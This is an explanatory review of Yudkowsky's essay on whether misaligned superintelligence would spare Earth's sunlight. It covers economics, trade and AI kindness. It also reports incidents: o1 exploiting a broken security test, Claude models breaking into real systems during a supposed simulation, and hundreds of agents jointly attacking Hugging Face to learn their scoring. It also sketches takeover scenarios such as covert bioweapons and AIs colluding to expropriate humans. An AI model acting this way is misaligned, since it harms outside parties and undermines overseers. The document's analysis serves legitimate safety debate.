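# Yudkowsky's essay "The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight"

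## What does the essay argue, and what claim was it answering?

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is a 2024 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. It concerns misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than any human, or all of humanity, at nearly every task, and whose goals do not include what humans want or need. Yudkowsky was answering a claim common among supporters of effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement in favour of building advanced AI as fast as possible. The claim is that the solar system is so large, and Earth so small a part of it, that superintelligences will have no use for Earth's resources and will leave it alone. The optimism in the tweet that Yudkowsky quotes as his target was based only on this difference in size, not on any expectation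 that someone would make an AI care about people.

The essay began as a Twitter thread. LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, has carried it since 23 September 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also has a copy on its website, ending with his later replies to critics. The person who posted the thread on LessWrong first suggested the title "Bernard Arnault won't give you $77", after the French luxury-goods billionaire in the main analogy. Yudkowsky replied that this hid the main point, and proposed a line about AI not leaving just a little sunlight for Earth. A reader then complained that the title obscured how much the essay leaves open, since an AI might spare humanity for reasons the essay never discusses, and the present wording followed. Another reader wanted "unaligned" added before "superintelligences".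 That change was never made, so the title still sounds like a forecast even though the essay argues for a conditional claim.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

The essay's example of an AI that uses everything is one that builds a Dyson shell, a hypothetical set of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. The collectors use this energy and then give it off as infrared heat, which plants cannot live on. To keep life on Earth going, the builder would have to leave a hole for ordinary sunlight to reach the planet.

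Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, intercepts a disc of area π*r*². Its share is therefore *r*²/(4*d*²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with *r* at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Yudkowsky took his figure from o1, then OpenAI's latest model, and checked only its order of magnitude. A LessWrong reader later used the exact formula for the angle Earth covers and got the same answer.

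That share of Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault would not notice losing $77, but he still will not send it to you just because you ask.

The essay's first premise is that an agent will not give up even a tiny share of its resources for something it does not want. If an AI can use the light that would have reached Earth to get slightly more of whatever it values, and Earth itself counts for nothing in its goals, then it does slightly better by capturing that light than by leaving a hole for it to pass through. In a larger solar system, the light would be a smaller share of the AI's total energy, but the AI would still have no reason to give it up.

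Many readers took this as a remark about billionaires, and Yudkowsky added a final clarification. He wrote that the analogy is narrow and does not accuse Arnault of never having done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky observes that this depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his $170 billion. Even a billionaire who spent $77 each on random things would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so any particular one would very probably get nothing.

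Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so in a much smaller solar system than this one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Humanity's survival would therefore depend much more on whether the AI cared about it than on the size of the solar system.

One reader set the logic out in three steps: (A) people will build superintelligence, (B) it will not value humans for their own sake, (C) it will kill them. The e/acc claim grants B but denies that C follows, because space is big. The essay defends the step from B to C against that one objection. On this narrow reading, the first premise is close to a truism, as Yudkowsky himself insists. The broad reading is that Earth will in fact lose its sunlight, which also requires A and B, and requires that a superintelligence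 that does not care about us have no other reason to spare us. Yudkowsky believes the broad claim, and the essay's tone often suggests it, but he did not set out to prove it here. He complained that people never stay with one argument long enough to see it fail. When told that size is no protection, they reply that AIs will love humans like parents; if he had started with parental love, somebody would have said that the solar system is large. A critic on LessWrong answered that the same standard applies to both sides, since refuting one argument for safety does not establish danger.

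### Two corrections

Readers found two faults in the picture of the hole in the shell. First, an AI able to enclose the Sun could also reach other stars and galaxies, and one commenter estimated that the picture understates its resources by a factor of about 10²⁰. Earth's sunlight would then be closer to 10⁻³⁰ of the AI's total resources than 10⁻¹⁰. The same commenter doubted that anyone's view depended on this, and it makes no difference to the first premise, because the AI would still give up something by sparing Earth. It matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the AI might have some faint reason to spare Earth, since an even fainter reason would now be enough. The second fault, raised by another reader, somewhat offsets the first. Energy is worth more early on, because probes that leave sooner can reach stars that the expansion of the universe will otherwise carry out of range. Sunlight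 in the first years is therefore worth more to the AI than its share of the eventual total suggests.

The second correction is about heat. If the shell sits inside Earth's orbit and has its hole, Earth gets its usual sunlight plus a similar amount of energy as infrared from the shell around the hole. Doubling the heat that a planet receives raises its absolute temperature by about 19 per cent, which for Earth means some fifty degrees Celsius. A shell outside Earth's orbit would warm it too. The reader who raised this thought the AI could steer its waste heat elsewhere or shield Earth with few extra resources, so the correction barely changes the estimate of what it would take to spare Earth. But it does mean that somebody would have to want Earth spared and do the engineering to protect it from a working Dyson shell.

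### Why would an AI want all the sunlight?

Everything so far assumes an AI that builds the shell. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, calling it an implicit lemma that some superintelligence will go hard enough to use all the sunlight, when each might instead take a few gigawatts and stop. He uses "going hard" to mean pursuing a goal tenaciously, with no point at which the agent stops. Much of his evidence bears on only one of these two traits, persistence and the lack of a stopping point.

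Yudkowsky's quick answer is that companies have a commercial reason to keep building more ambitious AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it a failure and build another. If OpenAI lost interest, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on. Similarly, some people retire after their first million, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. This is a good argument against the hope that *all* superintelligences will be modest, since a single exception would defeat that hope. But companies select for systems that do a lot of useful work for their owners, and a system can do that without wanting a star's worth of energy. The only way Yudkowsky sees to stop this commercial pressure is an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

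Yudkowsky's next reason is that training on hard problems teaches models to go hard. OpenAI trained o1 on hard questions and reinforced the chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. The model learned to notice its errors, back up and look for other routes, habits that Yudkowsky counts as components of going hard. He cites a 2024 security test in which o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start the software, and got the string. Yudkowsky argues that no equally simple version of o1 would reason through difficult questions yet give up when a test is broken. He expects that as companies, which advertise cures for cancer and ageing, train on harder problems, they will by default get systems that push harder.

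A LessWrong reader with some knowledge of such tests was less impressed. The reader said that these workarounds are common in security exercises, and that graders who would rather the model gave up can reward it for giving up. The reader expected that lesson to carry over to similar cases with little loss of ability, and added that business customers would rather buy a system that explains why a goal is out of reach than one that reaches it by alarming means. Yudkowsky allows that the training might hold on familiar kinds of problems, as long as the model isn't smart enough to reflect on what its makers did to it, but neither he nor the reader offered measurements.

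There have since been more serious examples than o1. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during what their instructions called a simulation. It attributed this to recklessness and to biased reading of the evidence that the systems were real. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents at OpenAI, many of which had started out with impossible tasks, joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, chiefly to learn how the test would score them. These models were far more tenacious than o1, which is the direction Yudkowsky predicted, but they were working on set tasks, and none of this is evidence of an unlimited appetite. Anthropic found no sign of goals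 beyond the exercise, and in some cases its models tried to stop. Some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which fits poorly with the idea that each agent was single-mindedly pursuing its own score.

It isn't evidence against one either, by a rule that Yudkowsky states himself. He imagines a reader who points to a clever, easygoing friend with no wish to rule the universe. Nobody has offered the friend the universe, he argues, and we can't infer that people would decline an option they have never had. He concedes that some people really would do nothing with such power. A sarcastic commenter used this to argue that if evolution has produced even a few minds like that, they can't be such an unnatural design. Yudkowsky's main reply is that the species behaves differently from its members. Plenty of people were content in peasant huts, but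 humanity as a whole kept going over the centuries until it knew why the stars burn. This reply returns to the commercial argument, in which the restless few determine the outcome.

### Stockfish, and programs that coast

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is Yudkowsky's clearest example of how ability and tenacity go together by default. It contests every pawn, without passion, because it searches for lines of play that end in its own victory. He says one could build a version that lets a beaten opponent have a pawn or two, but it would not be simpler to build.

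Some readers disputed the chess. One posted games in which a human who cared only about taking pawns had captured five or six before losing. One reply was that the balance of pawns is what counts, and the game with six captures ended with three pawns left for the human and two for Stockfish. Another was that pawns are worth nothing once the game is over. The more serious challenge came from other games:

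- HexHex is a program that plays the board game Hex. Its makers found it hard to train the program to finish off a game it had surely won. When they penalised long routes to victory, the penalty either did nothing or made the program play worse.
- KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, lost to an attack by Wang and colleagues because it stopped too early. Its opponent held a small corner and KataGo was set to take most of the board. KataGo judged that passing would do its chances no harm, the opponent passed as well, and a quirk of the scoring rules gave the opponent the game.
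- AlphaGo, in games against itself on which the professional player Michael Redmond has commented, would lead by a point or two with twenty moves left, play a few slack moves and win by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It never slackened so far as to lose.

These programs are strong, and they coast without anyone having designed them to. In HexHex, the extra work went into trying to remove the coasting. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about what is simpler to build. The programs coast because their goal is to win, a win by half a point counts in full, and past a certain stage further effort gains nothing. The same reader who described AlphaGo's habit had heard that Go programs trained to maximise their margin play viciously to the end. So whether a system coasts depends on whether its goal can be fully met, which its skill at the game does not determine.

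One defender of the essay granted that a generous Stockfish is possible. The program could give away a pawn whenever it was ahead by the equivalent of more than twenty pawns and would still be ahead by more than fifteen afterward. The defender wrote that this would work, but that someone who understands the program would have to add the rule, and that the rule would stay in place only because Stockfish has no robust way of improving itself. The point about adding a rule does not apply to HexHex, whose slackness nobody had to add. The point about self-improvement does, because none of these programs can rewrite its own goals or build a successor, and a superintelligence presumably could. AlphaGo's slack moves were also not gifts, since keeping or dropping the points made no difference to its goal.

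### Two technical arguments

Yudkowsky gives his last two reasons somewhat reluctantly, because in his experience people misread the technical version of an argument and then think they have refuted the plain one.

The first is about satisficers, which aim for a good enough outcome, whereas maximisers aim for the best one. A satisficer may not be safe, even if its target is modest and it seems likely to stop there, because it could reach that target by building a maximiser and setting it to work. Similarly, a very lazy person who could create tireless genies might well do so to avoid working.

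As stated, this argument shows that a satisficer is permitted to build a maximiser, not that it will. A rule that accepts any plan whose expected value is above some threshold would allow building a maximiser, but it would also allow every less disruptive plan above the threshold, so the agent needs some other way to choose among them. An agent that chooses the plan requiring least effort may delegate to a maximiser, while one that chooses the plan that disturbs the world least should not. The argument is stronger when read as one about drift, as Yudkowsky's talk of stability under perturbation suggests. If an agent redesigns itself or appoints successors many times, with a 1 per cent chance each time of ending up with a maximiser, the chance that it is still a satisficer after 500 rounds is below 1 per cent, since maximisers seldom have reason to change back. But the 1 per cent chance per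 round is invented for illustration, and a designer who foresaw the problem would try to make it zero.

The second argument is about the number of things an AI might want. Yudkowsky supposes that training leaves an AI with something like a hundred assorted wants rather than one tidy goal. He thinks a want that covers the whole world is simpler than one with an extra component limiting it in space, time and effort, so probably at least one of the hundred has no limit. A little more energy always helps satisfy that one. Even if the other ninety-nine are fully met, the AI still has a use for more sunlight until the shell around the Sun is closed.

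This argument's structure is sound, and it is the strongest of his reasons because it explains why limited wants do not offset an unlimited one. The conclusion depends on how often wants have limits. If each of the hundred wants has a 95 per cent chance of being limited, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are is about 0.6 per cent, rising to 37 per cent if each has a 99 per cent chance. The reason for thinking unlimited wants are common is again a claim about simplicity, of the kind that fared badly with the game-playing programs.

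*On Eating the Sun*, a separate essay, supports the second premise in a way that relies less on what any single AI wants. The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy locked up in its mass. Almost any project could use more computing. If many AIs compete, those that turn more of the Sun into machines gain an advantage, and the others must follow or lose. If they coordinate, they may be more careful about steps they cannot easily reverse, but they could always convert the machines into something else later. The essay predicts that in either case at least half of the Sun's mass-energy will go into machines, fuel and the like within 10,000 years. The competitive case is more convincing, because even an AI with modest goals would need resources to protect them, while the coordinated case still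 assumes that whoever is in charge is in a hurry to compute. In both cases, sparing Earth would take more than leaving a hole in the Dyson shell. A star of half the Sun's mass gives off only a few per cent of the Sun's light, so an AI that had taken the Sun apart would have to light Earth artificially.

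## Could humanity pay for its sunlight through trade?

An AI that wants every watt might still leave Earth its light if humans could give it something more valuable in return. People who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, the result, usually credited to David Ricardo, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the result and illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

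| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours alone | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make ten hotdogs, it could make 22.5 buns, whereas Sylvania could make only 15 in the time it takes to make ten hotdogs, so Sylvania should specialise in hotdogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hotdogs that would have taken it 9 hours to make, which saves it one hour. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hotdogs instead of 20 hours baking the buns, which saves it five.

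Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes both countries survive. It doesn't show that Sylvania's workers produce enough to live on, or that Freedonia would rather trade for Sylvania's hotdogs than take its land. He gives a historical example of each problem. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and some went to glue factories. Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but their labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land.

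Humans would also have to offer a superintelligence more than it could get without them. Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't find a cheaper one. Similarly, humans would have to turn Earth's sunlight into something a superintelligence values more than whatever it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

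Yudkowsky is right that comparative advantage does not guarantee Earth's survival. But whether trade would fail depends on how much humans could earn from their work and whether they would keep the property they already have.

### Would human work pay enough to live on?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computers. In the model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of labour. Because computers can replace people at any task, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than the equivalent computing power costs, so wages converge on that cost. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

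Because of comparative advantage, humans may keep some work that computers could do, since computers are more valuable elsewhere, such as in reducing existential risks, an example Fortune (2026) quotes from the paper. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument that AGIs would keep humans around for the same reason that humans might find it useful to trade with ants.

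A share of income that shrinks toward zero can still be a good wage if total income is large enough, and in Restrepo's model average wages end up higher than before AGI. This is because the model assumes that output depends only on people and computers, and that doubling both doubles output. Workers could therefore always run the old economy among themselves, and in a competitive market they would not, on average, accept less than they would earn that way. But the old economy needs land and sunlight, which the model does not include as separate inputs.

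*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, adds land as an input. Output is A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (now including AGIs), K is capital such as factories, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. If *c* were 0.1, for illustration, millionfold growth in labour and capital would cut wages to a quarter of their original level, unless A also quadrupled.

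Barnett thinks technology might well keep up for many years, but it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding AGIs lowers wages, much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages had a floor then, because labour became scarce when workers starved, and pay recovered. With AGIs in the labour force, the floor is the cost of running an AGI, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. The model supports the direction of these guesses but doesn't produce the numbers.

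The long-run case is the relevant one for Yudkowsky's scenario, where energy is scarce. Suppose an AI can do a person's work on the 100 watts a human body uses. Ignoring hardware costs, Restrepo's rule then gives the person a wage worth 100 watts. Crops store only around 1 per cent of the light they receive, so that wage would buy enough light to grow about one watt of food. If the AI needed 10,000 watts to match a person, the person could just about afford the light to grow their own food. Even then, eight billion people would together earn the value of 80 terawatts, less than a twentieth of 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on Earth. On these numbers, wages might keep people alive in some compact arrangement but would not come close to paying for a sunlit planet.

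Human work could escape this rule if customers wanted it *because* a human had done it. A LessWrong commenter who criticised the essay gave the example of the Amish, who earn money from novelty goods without their customers having to care about them. In a vast economy, a tiny fraction of demand might support everyone. One reply was that a single person who copied themselves without limit could meet that demand and drive the price back down. A more basic difficulty is that the customers would mostly be AIs, and nobody has given a reason for a misaligned AI to want human-made goods.

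Barnett separates wages from welfare, and expects that people could avoid starvation by living on investments, government payments and charity. But he says humans might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

### Would humans keep what they own?

In the hotdog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. Suppose that Sylvania's land would save it four hours, and that seizing and holding the land costs the equivalent of two. Freedonia then gains two hours from conquest and only one from trade. If holding the land costs three and a half hours, trade is better. In general, taking pays when

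V − C > G,

where V is the value of what the stronger party takes, C is the cost of taking it, and G is the gain from continued trade. All three have to cover the same period. Much of the cost of a conquest comes at the start, while the land goes on yielding, so an AI that plans for a million years might find a war worthwhile that no government would. The condition also limits what the weaker party can hope to hold on to by bargaining: property worth no more than C + G.

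In some conquests, G plays no part. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 post by the LessWrong user Sherrinford, explains that Ricardo's result compares trading with being left alone, so it applies only to parties that own themselves and can refuse. Horses never had that choice. In the post's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want each country to specialise in what it is relatively best at, because that produces the most wine and cloth, but the Portuguese would get only what the dictator chose to give them. A conqueror who can command labour as well as seize land loses nothing by ending trade. Even if humans could make better use of Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence, the superintelligence could probably force them to do so without paying them. In LessWrong's review of 2024, Sherrinford still endorsed the post and still found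 the idea of humans trading with a superintelligence rather strange.

The critic who brought up the Amish thinks C has had too little attention, and complains that Yudkowsky never shows that trade would fail. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss what humans might have to offer, or why countries trade with much weaker countries while humans don't trade with animals. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but the benefits would presumably not justify even that small effort. An AI would have reasons not to kill people for their atoms, similar to the reasons a completely selfish man has to obey the law. It would get very little, because the same atoms are abundant elsewhere. It would also have to overcome the people and whatever laws protected them, and other AIs would learn that it was dangerous to deal with.

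The essay is about sunlight, though, so we should price sunlight rather than atoms. Earth receives around 170,000 terawatts of it, thousands of times as much power as humanity uses today. V only has to exceed C + G, however small that power is next to the Sun's total output.

The comparison with Costa Rica has another weakness. *AGI and war* argues that countries gain little from conquest today because people are the most valuable thing a country has. Most of the value of production goes to human work, so a war destroys much of what the winner would want, and captured people are hard to control. If machines do the work, the valuable things are land, energy and the machines. Peace between unequal countries today is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because V is low for a reason that AGI would remove.

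Barnett has a different counterexample to the idea that the strong simply wipe out the weak. He argues that giving mosquitoes stored blood in return for never biting anyone would be cheaper for humans than eradicating them, but the deal fails because nobody can negotiate with a mosquito. Better technology might lower the cost of both eradication and stored blood. The example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a difference in power settles the matter. But humans would be paying mosquitoes to stop doing harm, so it supports a bargain with an AI only while humans can harm or hinder it. Supplying blood would also be a yearly expense, whereas eradication is mostly a single one.

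### How long would the costs of taking stay high?

Several replies to the critic held that advanced technology would bring C close to zero. One described an AI that secretly builds a virus able to spread around the world before anyone shows symptoms, or tiny machines that enter people's bloodstreams and explode on a signal, leaving humans no chance to fight back. The critic agreed that if C were zero, any benefit would justify killing humans, but expected such technology to develop gradually and in many hands, with defences improving alongside it. The reply was that nobody has a theory of how fast AI abilities rise with investment, so nobody can rule out one system getting far ahead of the rest.

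Whether trade could work depends heavily on how fast AI progresses, and both sides are guessing about that. An AI with no rivals doesn't need to worry about its reputation. If it is growing quickly, it also can't easily convince anyone that it will honour a bargain once it is strong enough to break it. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* defends the view that parties usually lose more through war than through trade, but only if they are rational, well enough informed and able to negotiate successfully. A sudden leap in one party's power would make it harder for them to stay well informed and to negotiate.

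If progress is gradual, the more hopeful scenario depends on law. Barnett expects AIs with their own goals to seek legal rights and earn property by working rather than overthrow existing institutions. Humans would become economically obsolete but retire in comfort. The critic on LessWrong adds that AIs would hesitate to set a precedent for expropriation. On this view, people leave Jeff Bezos his billions largely because a rule that let them take his money would also let others take theirs.

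But by then AIs would be producing almost everything while humans drew an income from it. One reader pointed out that the AIs would only need to agree among themselves to stop paying. The critic doubted that they could, because agreement among quadrillions of AIs might be very hard, and AIs would vary so widely in intelligence that they might not divide from humans at all but along some other line, such as workers against owners. Barnett similarly objects to talk of "the AI" staging a coup when there might be a billion copies, which would face all the usual problems of organising a coup. The reader replied that superintelligences able to align weaker AIs would form large groups with shared goals, and that once technology had matured they could work out whether expropriating humans would ever harm them later.

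The reader's argument is stronger in the long run. Copies of one model have much more in common than human conspirators do, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face managed to work together during a test. Their aim was short-lived and far narrower and simpler than dividing up an economy, but their cooperation suggests that having many AIs is not much protection by itself.

Property rights also last only while someone enforces them. When a reader asked who would make a superintelligence keep its contracts, the critic answered that other AIs would, under laws descended from today's. *On owning galaxies* allows that AIs might respect one another's property, as countries observe international law because war is often worse for them. But it argues that AIs would have no interest in protecting human property under such an agreement, because humans would not be parties to it. Inherited laws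 might cover humans at first, but the AIs that enforced those laws could also change them.

Humans could also lose their property legally. AIs might outbid farmers for land, lobby for favourable rules, or sell people contracts they could not understand. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked how dogs could hold property, even with full legal protection, without somebody cheating them out of all of it. Asked about AIs buying up farmland, Barnett replied that the economy would be rich enough to provide for everyone easily through welfare, dividends, gifts and some jobs that people prefer humans to do. But even if supporting humans were cheap, that alone would not give a misaligned AI a reason to do it.

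Barnett also expects some people to upgrade their minds or move them onto computers, which could keep them useful as trading partners. The reader who raised the coordination problem doubted that humans could do this safely in time, because they would first have to work out how to change themselves without losing or distorting their values, while AIs kept advancing. People who lived on computers would also not need ordinary sunlight, so even if they could support themselves through trade, they might not pay to keep sunlight reaching Earth.

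## Would a trace of kindness be enough to save Earth?

The most common complaint about Yudkowsky's essay is that he picks weak opponents. He responds at length to people who think comparative advantage will protect humans, but leaves out Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead a team at OpenAI. Christiano thinks an AI might care about humans very slightly. That could be enough if Earth's sunlight is a tiny share of what the AI owns. This doesn't contradict the essay's narrow claim about AIs that don't care about humans at all, but it does cast doubt on the broad claim that Earth will lose its light.

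Choosing Arnault as the example left Yudkowsky open to this complaint. By one reader's count, Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter recalled that an earlier version of the thread used Bill Gates and explained that he gives money away, but for his own purposes and not to you. Yudkowsky expected readers to get stuck on Gates's charity, so he switched to Arnault and dropped the explanation.

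Other readers thought a request for a gift was the wrong analogy, because people on Earth only want to keep what they already have. One compared them to a founder who loses a company to Arnault in a takeover and then asks him for a $77 pension, which the real Arnault might well grant. Another pointed out that Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everyone alive, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. This reader thought Arnault would probably spend $77 to save a harmless alien species.

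The sharpest reply was that humanity is not special among all the things an AI could spend resources on. In its imagined scenario, humans beg a future GPT-100 for their planet. GPT-100 answers that every GPT-99 and GPT-98 would then want one too, and that humans did very little for the Neanderthals or the millions of species they wiped out. But unlike most rival causes, humanity already exists and built the AI. An AI could ignore the beings it might create, but it has to do something about the people who already exist, even if that is only to let them die. This makes humanity easier to care about, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to care.

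### Christiano's argument

Christiano made his case in 2023, in comments on a post by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. He defines "kindness" as the share of its resources that an agent would devote to helping existing weak agents get what they want. Humans kill cows when they benefit from it, but not for arbitrarily small gains, and Christiano thinks that humanity as a whole would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to what weak creatures want. He read Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this. He asked what justified that confidence, since humans, the only smart minds anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder.

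Such small amounts of kindness use almost none of an agent's resources, so evolution and training exert little pressure to remove them. A mind with many unrelated wants is also more likely to have a kind one among them. Yudkowsky makes the same kind of argument when he says that at least one of a hundred assorted wants is probably unlimited. If each of the hundred independently had a 1 per cent chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind want would be 63 per cent. If each had a 0.01 per cent chance, it would be about 1 per cent. Anyone who uses the hundred wants to argue that an AI will take all the sunlight therefore needs a separate reason to think that kind wants are far rarer than unlimited ones.

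Yudkowsky's reason is that human kindness grew out of a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of kinship and debts, and used empathy to predict one another. In Christiano's summary of this view, aliens that evolved might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and AIs made by machine learning almost no chance. Christiano thinks the number of accidents supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate influences each made humans kinder, other minds will have their own mix of influences, and the combined effect should vary less than if kindness had depended on a single accident. AIs have some obvious influences towards kindness, since they learn by imitating humans and do well in training when they appear kind.

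He also rejects the suggestion that humans think kindness is common merely because they have it. That would be a fair objection to someone who expected AIs to like art. But he argues that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans did not pick the question to suit themselves. He does accept one difference from evolution, which mostly shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He thinks continued training would eventually remove kindness if kindness were a handicap in training, and otherwise probably wouldn't.

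Some LessWrong commenters wanted to focus less on minds in general and more on the AIs that companies are likely to build first. Roger Dearnaley argued that a model trained on human writing starts with roughly the human range of kindness, and that training it to be helpful and harmless seems to make it kinder. He expected an agent built from such a model to be about as kind by default as humans, who create nature reserves. Seth Herd agreed that this makes slight kindness more likely, but warned that nobody knows which of a system's goals will last once it begins to revise them. Others replied that a model can produce kind words without wanting anything, and that the human range includes people who did not care about anyone outside their own group.

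The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic described support some of this caution, because extensive training in helpfulness had not made those models careful with outsiders' systems. But Christiano's argument requires only a trace of concern, and training that copies humans and rewards helpfulness seems more likely to produce that than picking a mind at random from all possible minds.

### What would it cost to spare Earth?

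The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it is easy to calculate how much power an AI that owned only this star would leave for Earth at different levels of kindness.

| Share of the Sun's output | Power in terawatts | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 380 million | Earth's sunlight about 2,200 times over |
| A billionth | 380,000 | Earth's sunlight about twice over |
| A trillionth | 380 | 0.2 per cent of Earth's sunlight |

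A trillionth of the Sun's output is too little to keep Earth lit, but it is nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky allows for running eight billion human bodies. Growing their food under lamps would take about 80 terawatts, on the earlier figure for crops, which is still less than that trillionth. An AI with a trillionth of kindness could therefore keep everyone alive while letting the forests and oceans freeze.

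These figures assume a hole that follows Earth around its orbit, so collectors have to move out of its way. A fixed gap along the whole orbit would take up a share *r*/*d* of the shell, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, using the radius and distance from the original calculation. That is more than 90,000 times as much as the moving hole, and more than a millionth of the Sun's output. But an AI with many stars could spare either amount. With 450 stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their combined output would equal all of Earth's sunlight, and with about 43 million, it would equal the sunlight let through the fixed gap. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars.

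In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that an AI that wanted people to survive would lose the most from delay, rather than from giving up sunlight, because it would have to hold back its industry while it protected them. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving Earth itself would use more resources than keeping people in shelters, though still probably less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running their minds on computers might take a trillionth.

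The delay comes when the AI has the least to spare. An impatient AI might not want to wait even a month, and AIs racing one another might fear that pausing for the humans would make them lose. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong commenter, argued that such competition would wear away small amounts of caring over successive generations of AIs, unless the AIs learned to coordinate first. Greenblatt answered that an AI can pursue power now and be kind later, so competition doesn't have to select against kindness. He allowed an exception for a race so fierce that it boiled the oceans before anyone could spare the resources to save people. In that race, air and food would no longer be readily available, and an AI willing to leave humans alone might not be willing to manufacture them.

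Picturing kindness as a budget that an AI sets aside is also misleading. In an example from a reader of Greenblatt's notes, an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from using a star for its own purposes, and gains 10 from giving a star to humans. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up millions of stars to avoid killing them. Yet it would never give humans a star of their own, because it gains more from using the star itself. An AI that always wants more energy could therefore still leave a hole for Earth's sunlight, if it minds losing the humans more than losing the light.

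A trace of kindness doesn't protect a creature from a killer who cares more about what it gains from the death. People kill cows by the billion because they like beef, even though most would probably switch to identical meat at the same price if it didn't require killing.

### Would an AI care in the right way?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares observes that plenty of horses are still alive, long after they stopped being economically useful, because some humans like having them around. An AI would likewise spare humans if it liked having them around more than anything it could make from their atoms. Soares considers it a large unsolved problem to get an AI to care in that way.

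Soares told Christiano that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying humans' preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would do it in precisely the right way. He calls the quality Christiano describes "pseudokindness", because the word "kindness" has too many other associations, and he doubts that humans have it. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. An agent may therefore spend nothing on a weak preference if it can use the same resources for something it likes slightly better. An AI might also satisfy preferences by granting wishes, and only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting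 the baby grow up.

Christiano replied that ordinary people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help will try something else. Even without a complete theory of what the creature would want after long reflection, they can notice that it doesn't want to be murdered. Soares answered that he worried more about creatures who welcome every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

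That is a serious danger, but it could only arise if people stayed alive. Soares partly conceded this. He said the conversation was moving him towards thinking that a misaligned AI might warp existing humans in some direction it preferred rather than kill them, though he had not settled on how likely this was.

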